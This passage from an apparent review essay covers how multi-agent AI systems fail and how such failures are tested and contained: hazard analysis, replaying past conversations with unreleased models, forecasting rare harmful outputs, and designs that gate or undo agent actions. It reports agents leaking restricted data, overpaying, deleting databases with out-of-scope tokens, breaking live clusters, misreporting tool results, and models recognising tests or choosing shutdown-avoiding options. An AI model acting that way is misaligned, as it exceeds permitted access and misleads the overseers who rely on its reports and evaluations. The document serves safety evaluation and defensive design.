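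Ma and colleagues use "interaction failure" for any serious violation that a link between roles helped cause, even if an agent also broke its own rules. The service agents could look up the company's policy and the customer's earlier payments, but they checked the payments less often under stronger pressure. The specialist agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did in 90 runs. Whether these are component failures depends on whether the agents had a duty to check. The same difficulty arises with the empty payment date.

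The repairs are better evidence that the links mattered. Ma and colleagues changed only the controls in each workflow and kept the models, tasks and scoring the same. In one workflow, they attached the original requester's permissions to the request as it passed between agents. With that change, the agents disclosed no restricted information in 20 new runs and still answered every request. Across all five workflows, the original failure appeared in 3 of 100 new runs. These retests used only one model. Ma and colleagues had also chosen the earlier runs to include failures, so the failure rate in those runs is not a fair baseline for the 3%. An automated audit of the new runs reported 30 other findings, most of them related risks or ordinary operational faults.

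### How far laboratory results carry over

The workplaces in these experiments are small and artificial. In EAIR, the customer is another AI model that tries to get as much compensation as it can, and the company caps compensation at $40. A real company has more staff who might notice a problem, but also many more rules and records that could conflict. A company can therefore infer very little about its own failure rate from the rates in these experiments. Like postmortems, the experiments are better evidence that a kind of failure can occur than of how often it does.

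A related worry is that researchers find the failures they planted themselves. Ma and colleagues built each workflow around a failure they had already described, so a high failure rate partly reflects their skill in setting up the workflow. Zhang and colleagues planted less in Agent Security Bench, but they chose each agent's new tool so that using it could have serious consequences, such as shutting down a system. Planting failures does give researchers a known answer to check results against. EAIR's automated auditor identified all 44 planted failures among 100 records. It also reported problems in 33 of the 56 records without the planted failure, but there was no known answer to check those reports against. Failures that nobody has thought of are unlikely to appear in a workflow built by hand, which is one reason to replay records of real use instead.

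Automated grading is another source of error. When Ma and colleagues replaced the auditor's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Grok 4.20, the auditor flagged only 18 of the 44 records with planted failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges given identical inputs and definitions could disagree about why a run had failed. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience also disagreed at times when sorting failures into four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar scale for more than two people. The counts of failure types are therefore less reliable than they look. Results that don't depend on a judge deserve more weight, such as the total in EAIR's payment ledger, the size of a bank transfer, or the software tests in CooperBench.

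Developers also replace models faster than researchers can publish, so published results may not hold for current models. This is a serious problem for the tool-access experiment, because Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B are old and the rates differed greatly even between those two. It is less of a problem for EAIR. GPT-5.6 Terra did better than the average model in all five workflows but still exceeded the cap in two of six runs and disclosed restricted information in six of nine. No model was the safest in every workflow, and a model's rank in one was a poor guide to its rank in another. A company could therefore upgrade to a model with better overall scores and get worse results in the workflow that matters most to it.

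### Findings that recur across designs

Agents seldom check what another agent tells them. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each with private documents and tools. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. Although their automated tagging may have missed some cases and they make no claim about rates, finding none in so many runs is notable.

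Ma and colleagues found a clear example when they ran their auditor on 100 of the older MAST traces. One agent reported that a software library still had to be installed before the test could run, and it included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the repair verified, much as the paying agent misread an empty date.

Poor checking also distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. Using MAST's labels, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, and large gaps with two other models. Some of that gap is almost inevitable, since a run is more likely to succeed if an agent catches its errors. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates between downloadable models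 and found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. The models failed to recover from a mistake in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. A tester who looks only for mistakes by individual agents would therefore learn little about which teams will fail.

Agents can reach a good final result despite a failure along the way. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, the agents for a client and a vendor filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the dispute. EAIR's service agents likewise finished serving the customer but exceeded the cap. Testers can catch such failures only if they also examine the messages and actions that led to the result.

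Several teams improved results by changing how the parts worked together while keeping the same model. Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate of ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents, by 15.6% when they added a step that checked each program against its original purpose. The reorganised pairs in *Relic* and the repaired workflows in EAIR also improved results, although in each case the researchers were testing their own design. Pitre and colleagues found no significant reduction in failures when they increased teams from three agents to seven, but giving the agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required several facts.

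## Methods for predicting interactions before release

Before releasing an agent, a company needs to look for failures that nobody has thought of yet. Its engineers can search the design methodically for combinations that could do harm. This works even if nobody has used the system, but it doesn't give failure rates. The engineers can also run a new model on records of past use and count what goes wrong. This gives failure rates, but only for situations that resemble the records.

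### Searching a design for hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the kind of hazard analysis that Google's engineers applied to their quota tool. It grew out of Leveson's account of accidents as a loss of control. As Leveson and Thomas explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018), it has four steps:

1. Name the losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
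2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. Go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some context. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because someone gives it when they shouldn't, because it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
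4. Work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about or how the system could fail to carry out a safe one.

An example from the handbook shows why the context matters. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When drivers took the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, the device disabled the cars once the ferries moved. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Checking for broken parts would not have revealed the problem, but asking when the "disable" command would be unsafe might have led an engineer to think of a car being carried by something else.

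### A calendar agent, step by step

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to the calendar assistant described earlier, which moves a meeting and reveals the user's medical appointment in its email to coworkers. Their short paper goes from losses to requirements without setting out a control structure or listing unsafe commands, so the versions of those steps given here are illustrations based on the agent's three tools.

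The analysis starts with the people affected. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so another loss is a late announcement. The hazard that can lead to the leak is an email that contains private information.

In the control structure, the user instructs the agent, and the agent sends commands to the calendar and the email service. The calendar returns every event with all its details. Drawing this structure is enough to reveal a weakness in the paper's example, where the user approves the meeting's new time without seeing the wording of the email. The only person who would recognise the private detail therefore can't stop the agent from sending it.

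The third step takes each command in turn. For "send email", it might produce this list:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The email includes details of an event that the recipient isn't attending |
| Wrong time or order | The agent announces the new time before the calendar has accepted it |
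| Stopped too soon | The agent notifies two of the five people at the meeting |

A causal scenario for the second row is easy to write. The agent needs the full list of events to find the conflict, the list doesn't show who may see what, and a considerate email usually gives a reason for the change.

Doshi and colleagues then state two requirements. Emails should include only the essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it, and attendees should hear promptly about every change. A model may follow such sentences most of the time, but nobody can verify that it always will. The researchers therefore rewrite them as rules that separate software could enforce:

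- An event's details are private to people who aren't attending it, as is anything derived from them, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

The privacy rule uses an appointment's guest list to determine who may know about it, so the software doesn't need to recognise that the appointment is medical or embarrassing. The rule does need reliable labels on the data, which are hard to track once a model has combined several tool results into one text. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply the labels through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A company could probably trust the labels from its own tools, but third-party tools would need some form of certification.

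To test the idea, the researchers described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a language for formal models. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when the rules and required confirmations were in place. Under those restrictions, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The result is strong, but it applies to a simplified description, and the researchers had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a real agent. They also started from the leak as their example, so the case shows how to turn a known hazard into a checkable rule, but is weaker evidence that STPA would have found the hazard.

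### What analyses of AI systems have found

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) provides better evidence of what STPA can find. The researchers deliberately chose a product that looks harmless, an assistant that recommends hiking trails using a model, some instructions and a connection to a trail database. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o for much of the listing, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not have anticipated the hazard that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

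They later examined the decision to replace one version of the model with another. In one scenario, staff might trust the new version's improvements without checking how it works with the system's APIs. This interaction failure is specific enough that an engineer could test for it by running each new version with the real trail database before the switch. They also found that nothing ensured anyone would look at their first remedy, a monitoring dashboard.

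The length of the list doesn't show how good it is. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards for the whole system and add detail later. Some of the 50 hazards that Hong and colleagues list, such as the lack of a central dashboard, describe a missing remedy more than a dangerous state. They acknowledge that the harms they identified ranged from far-fetched to worth addressing and that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They don't compare the list with the problems users later had, so the share it would have caught is unknown.

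*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and a group of image generators. The method's steps could be applied to all three, with adaptations for problems such as opaque models. The paper reports that STPA can detect hazards that build up from separate issues, which people would miss if they examined only the data or only the model. Gathering the information was slow. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

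*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers carry out STPA. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, two parts of an analysis attributed to different model versions, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The first two could happen even if every answer from the model were correct.

### What depends on the analysts

The fourth step has been the least systematic. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" compared with the search for unsafe commands. A simple way to do it is to ask experts on the system why a controller might give the unsafe command, which took less than 15 minutes in one real project. Thomas proposes a more formal search that covers four places where things can go wrong:

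- The controller has correct information but still gives an unsafe command.
- The controller's information is wrong, late or missing.
- The controller acts correctly, but its command arrives late, changed or not at all, or a command arrives from somewhere else.
- The right command arrives, but the equipment or program that receives it behaves unsafely anyway.

Thomas lists 14 projects that used this approach, including one with Google, and reports that all of them found critical scenarios that earlier searches had missed. That is encouraging, but nobody knows what the new approach misses. Thomas helped develop STPA and is reporting on his own improvement to it. He says the formal version depends less on who does the analysis but takes longer to teach.

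In the paying agent example, a structured method helps the team find the right question, but answering it takes knowledge of the accounting system. Step three leads almost automatically to the unsafe command "the agent pays an invoice that the company has already settled". The second item on Thomas's list then prompts the team to ask how the agent's information could fail to show that an invoice is settled. The answer is that the accounting system leaves the date empty after a combined transfer. A team made up only of AI engineers might instead write "the database could be out of date" and move on. A language model could suggest more possibilities, but it is unlikely to suggest a quirk in one company's records unless somebody supplies the documentation.

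*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise warns that the subjective opinions of the experts who carry out STPA can make its results inconsistent or biased. Drawing the control structure diagram also takes skill. In a two-day workshop, Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful one, and choosing the right level of detail was a major challenge. Participants made a solid start but needed more experience and expert guidance.

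STPA also excludes likelihood by design. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and tell analysts to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard against it already exists. A company can therefore learn from a finished analysis that its agent might pay an invoice twice, but not how often to expect this.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Estimating a rate takes data from real use. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method it calls deployment simulation, which replays records of past use with an unreleased model to estimate how that model will behave after release. The full account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The procedure is simple:

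1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
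4. Another model grades the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with that misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to check a train time, and the old model answered without looking it up. The researchers discard that answer, give the new model the same conversation, and check whether it looks up the time or invents one. In a large random sample of conversations, such cases should appear about as often as they do in ordinary use.

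Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine covered conduct such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned, or claiming to have finished a task. They used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations, with identifying details automatically removed, all came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

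The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with attached files, and programs that call the models directly. Those are the places where companies connect a model to their own systems, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI had previously relied on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts test how a model handles difficult situations, but do not measure how often those situations arise. Williams and colleagues compared this method with deployment simulation on harmful-content categories over three launches. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

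The gap is partly due to one category, extremist content. The difficult prompts in that category produced no failures with any of the models, so they predicted no change at any of the three launches, and each prediction counted as a miss. Without that category, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. Simulation still scores higher, but ten cases are too few to be sure by how much.

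The method also predicts actual rates. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be about 15 or 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
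|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because the rate more than tripled and simulation predicted it almost exactly. The last forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

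Simulation scored better than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but the test found no evidence that its average score was better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the old figures were already good forecasts for them. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation had the smaller error in eight. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a release decision, which is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which categories will change. A company that used simulation for every category would have gained accuracy on some and lost it on others.

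The forecasts in the main analysis were partly made after release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 was in use, and registered a second set on 20 April before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors. They disclosed these changes, which makes the work easier to judge. None of the three versions showed a significant advantage over the old rates.

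The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has less evidence behind it. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind from this period, the calculator behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit found it when run afterwards on a simulation of that launch. They treat this as limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

### Why some forecasts missed

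A replay can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error after GPT-5.4's release. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages were exactly right in this replay, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared it with a replay based on GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of the difference in users' messages.

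The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and they have since corrected the software. The same model behaved differently because of what surrounded it, as in the Claude Code failures.

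Tool use is harder to reproduce in a test because an agent's session may include hundreds of tool calls, and the replies depend on files, websites and databases that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict. To avoid both problems, OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools.

The researchers tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They replayed the sessions with the newer GPT-5.5 and used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' replies. To make the replies realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. When a command needed nothing outside the copied code, GPT-5.4 could run it there and return the real result.

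Another model then saw the real ending of a session and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra resources, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart.

That is a large improvement, but a realistic reply may still differ from the one the real system would have given. Suppose a new agent queries an invoice that the old agent never looked up. The imitation might fill in a payment date because most settled invoices have one, even if the real record has none. The test would then miss the double payment. Read-only access to the actual accounting records would avoid this, so for interaction failures it may matter more than how convincing the imitation is.

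### Tests that models recognise

Models seldom recognise replay as a test, which is another advantage it has over most tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete session records and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation.

| Source of the session | Share that GPT-5.2 classed as an evaluation |
|---|---|
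| Conventional evaluations, by type | 98.9% to 100% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% |
| Real use | 5.38% |

Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognizable. The real conversations misclassified as tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. On SWE-Bench, a public programming test, GPT-5.2 classed every session as an evaluation, but its reasoning never mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. On a set of tests for scheming, such remarks appeared in 26.8% of sessions, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in simulation. Awareness of being tested is therefore likely to distort results most in tests of whether a model behaves well when it thinks nobody is checking. Mistaking real use for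 a test can also cause harm, as it did when Anthropic's models treated real companies' systems as part of an exercise.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even a perfect replay can reveal only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. If a failure occurs in one conversation out of 10 million, the chance that a sample of one million contains no example is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90.5%, so the failure has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the researchers would need about 30 million conversations. A service that handled 50 million conversations a day would produce about five such failures every day.

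By the same arithmetic, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A million clean conversations therefore rule out rates above roughly three in a million, but that limit is still 30 times the rate in the example.

In practice the limits are higher. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. Detecting a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples, because an audit may overlook a single odd response. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least once in about 35,000 conversations.

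Many failures in business tasks are common enough to find by testing an agent on past records. If an agent would pay one invoice in 3,000 twice, a random sample of about 9,000 past invoices has a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the mistake. A mid-sized company may well have that many.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Sampling loses information if it records only whether a failure happened. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 is more likely to fail than one that refuses 999,999 times out of a million, but a single trial would probably show a refusal from both. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such differences to predict failures that had not appeared in testing.

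For each request, the researchers measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, either by generating many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. They then looked at how the highest probability in a sample of requests rises as the sample grows. It rises because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective request, and the rise follows a fairly regular pattern.

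A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the forecast works:

| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) | Forecast |

Between the first two rows, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests, to 2.67 and then 1.78. This means that the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in each test sample, which uses more of the data than the two points in the example.

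One study tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request among 90,000 would elicit such instructions, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

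A tenfold difference can separate a negligible risk from one that needs attention. Small probabilities also add up over many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

One experiment by Jones and colleagues bears more directly on combined systems because it tests a model together with its instructions. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a company might give a model, such as for roles in sales or medicine, and asked whether any would make the model choose a harmful option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

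The forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times as many requests as the test sample contained. They also depended on later requests being of the same kind as the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they are not. For example, if a sample of invoices contains none that the company settled by combined transfer, the highest probability of a double payment for any invoice in it may be close to zero at every sample size, and extrapolation will produce a confident but wrong forecast.

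### Why new tools and connectors defeat replay

Replaying old conversations without a newly added tool cannot reveal failures that depend on that tool. Suppose a company's calendar assistant can list and change events but cannot send email. In its old records, the assistant suggests a new time and the user writes to colleagues. The company then adds a connector, a link to an outside service, that lets the assistant send the emails itself. If testers replay the old conversations without the connector, the assistant cannot leak a user's medical appointment by email, however many conversations they use.

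Switching the connector on during the replay helps only partly. The model might then send an email, which a grader could check. But the users in the old records didn't know the assistant could send email, so none of them asked it to "let everyone know why I'm late". The model imitating the tools would have no earlier replies from the email service to draw on. OpenAI's replays also stop after one response, so they would not show what the agent does when a colleague writes back. OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but those experiments were preliminary, and its main results came from ordinary chat.

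Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Sampling more of the risky conversations would not solve this problem if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use its new abilities.

For a new connector, a company has to begin with hazard analysis because it has no relevant records to replay. Once the first users have the tool, graders can count how often the unsafe commands listed in the analysis occur. For example, "The email includes details of an event that the recipient isn't attending" is specific enough to check automatically in the first few thousand sessions. The company can then replay those sessions when it changes the model.

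## Designs that limit what a model's actions can reach

Hazard analysis and replay both miss some failures, so a company also needs ways to limit the damage from a failure it didn't predict. Most of these designs loosen a link between the model and the systems it touches, so a person or a program can step in. They take time or money, or make the system less useful, and some of them create new ways to fail.

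### One database change, two designs

Suppose the company in the invoice example has paid 400 invoices through combined transfers, but their payment dates are missing from its accounting system. An engineer asks an agent to copy each date from the transfer's record. The agent matches invoices to transfers by supplier, so its command also adds dates to 60 unpaid invoices. Whenever a date is added, the accounting system emails the supplier to confirm payment.

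In a tightly coupled version, the agent holds a password with full access to the live database. It sends the command, the database changes 460 records within a second, and the emails go out. Someone could have stopped the change only before the agent sent the command, when no one had seen it yet. Engineers can restore the dates from a backup, but they can't unsend the 60 false confirmations.

A loosely coupled version has more steps:

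1. The agent can read the live database but not change it, so it submits the command as a proposal.
2. A fixed program rejects any proposal that touches another table or changes more than 1,000 records. This one passes.
3. The program runs the command on a copy. The company's reports already count invoices in combined transfers as paid, so a correct change would leave the total owed as it was. On the copy the total falls by €85,000, and the program stops the change.
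4. If nobody had written that check, an accountant would still see the lower total before deciding whether to approve the change.
5. If the accountant approved it anyway, the program would save the old dates, make the change and hold the emails for a day. Until the emails went out, staff could put the dates back without any supplier knowing.

The model makes the same mistake in both versions. The loose version can be stopped at any time up to a day after the change, but it also delays 400 correct confirmations. The limit of 1,000 records does not help, and the best protection in the loose version is the comparison of totals, which is there only if somebody thought to add it.

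### Permissions, environments and backups

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do when it makes a bad decision. PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a token meant for managing web domains. It could not have done so with a token that covered only domains, or with one that had expired an hour after its owner finished with it. Separate test and production environments apply the same idea to whole systems. If no test credential works in production, an agent that wrongly believes it is in the test environment can't damage the production system.

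Permissions do little to stop an agent from mistakenly using access it needs for its work. An agent that pays invoices must have permission to make payments, and that permission also lets it pay invoices it should reject.

Backups make it less likely that data an agent deletes is lost for good, provided that the agent's credentials don't give it access to the backups. They belong in a separate account, and someone has to practise restoring them. Even then, a firm that takes 300 bookings a day and backs up nightly can lose up to 300 bookings.

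The main drawback of narrow permissions is the work of maintaining them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Many users avoid this work by granting broader permissions than they need to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules permitted almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program to run.

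### Separating the proposal from the execution

PostgresAI, a company that sells database products, has tested a design much like the loosely coupled one. Its *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes frontier models working on live clusters running Postgres, a widely used database program. Each cluster had a primary machine that handled changes and a standby machine that kept a copy. Other programs used the databases at the same time, because a command that is harmless on an idle database can block everyone else on a busy one.

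Acting alone, the models broke live clusters 13 times. Even Claude Fable 5.2, which tied for the top score, violated an unstated rule against restarting the database in all five of its attempts at one task. Three of those attempts broke the live primary, and the other two stopped in rehearsal only because they exceeded a threshold the model had set. Grok 4.7 removed indexes, which speed up searches, because the usage count on the primary showed they were unused there. The count was correct, but a second machine relied on the indexes, and its performance collapsed.

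PostgresAI proposes dividing the work among three roles:

- **Analyst:** a model that investigates the problem and drafts a change but can't write to the live database.
- **Auditor:** a separate model that reviews the draft together with measurements from a rehearsal on a copy. It can approve the draft, reject it or send it back.
- **Actor:** a fixed program that runs the rehearsal and is the only part able to change the live database. It applies only approved steps.

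When the company ran the models' recorded changes through this design, the rehearsal and the auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 that were safe or unclassified. The low number of false alarms is at least as encouraging as the number of blocked harms, since a gate that rejected every change would have blocked all 13.

PostgresAI describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, so it doesn't show how well the design would work on new cases or with models that had worked inside it from the start. Thirteen harms is also a very small sample. Even if they were independent, the true share blocked could plausibly be as low as 64%, and Fable's five identical mistakes suggest that such errors tend to repeat. The article's author has a commercial interest in the result because he is the chief executive of PostgresAI, whose service tests changes on a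 copy of the customer's data.

The rehearsal used no language model, but it needs a second cluster that resembles the live one. PostgresAI notes that deleting a table takes milliseconds on a copy with 128 rows. In one of its scenarios, the live table takes up 5.1 tebibytes, and deleting it can stall the standby. Rehearsing that deletion at full size would require more than ten tebibytes across two machines, as well as realistic simulated traffic.

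A successful rehearsal can also mislead the auditor. GLM-5.3 approved a change that would have locked a large table because the test ran quickly on a small one. Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noise in the measurements and blocked almost everything. A company using this design would have to test its auditor as carefully as its analyst.

### Undo and delay

A delay between an action and its consequences helps only if someone learns about the action in time, as the rightsizer incident at Google showed. Undoing an action after it has taken effect is less reliable than it sounds.

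*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved the full state, the actor must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Of 536 tools that agents can use, the researchers judged that 333 change nothing and that 115 of the other 203 have effects nobody can reverse. The labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class.

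In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph of it. Restoring the saved file removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the changes kept the colleague's paragraph, but it had to leave the decision to a person if both edits were on the same line. In another experiment, an agent created a database table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also deleted the new row, so a check that compared the two states would have wrongly reported success.

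Reversing an update works better if the program restores an old value only where nobody has changed the row since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a program that did this kept later edits to other rows, and it did not reverse the update in a row that someone had since changed. They made the later edits one at a time, so the tests did not cover edits made during the rollback itself.

Engineers may also need to restore an agent's memory. If they roll back a database but the agent still has a record of completing the work, the agent may build on changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a note of the failed attempt for the agent to use.

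### Treating a whole task as one transaction

Databases have long grouped several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to everything an agent does in one task. The agent's changes to files go to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes the task, Cordon checks the pending changes and actions together, along with a record of which data influenced which result. It then either releases all the changes and actions or discards them all.

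Checking the whole task matters when each step looks harmless on its own. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both normal, so a program can detect the danger only if it can tell that the message came from the log.

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows and ran them with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows cover five types of risk that Cordon's rules were written to catch, so the test shows that the mechanism works on known dangers, but not how well it would work on unknown ones.

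Cordon's measured overhead was modest. When a preset policy approved every transaction, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, though a manager who read each change would take longer. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon undid a failed step in about four milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. It could resume in none of the 15 after a standard Git restore command, which typically left 73 differences behind.

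Cordon can't retract messages it has released or undo changes made through tools that bypass it. A system can only compensate for such actions, for example by refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, in which a language model writes these compensating actions before the task begins, so the same kind of model that may cause the problem also helps design the remedy.

### When the reply goes missing

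Sometimes an agent's action succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the action took effect. *UndoBench* (2026) tested this case in 2,880 trials. Agents that tried again repeated the effect in 512 of 960 trials (53%), which for a payment would mean paying twice.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. The agent's developers can't add this protection alone, because the service has to support the keys. In every trial on the three services in the test that did, the action took effect exactly once. The other services ignored the keys, so the success rate across all services rose only from 43% to 53%, a difference that may be due to chance.

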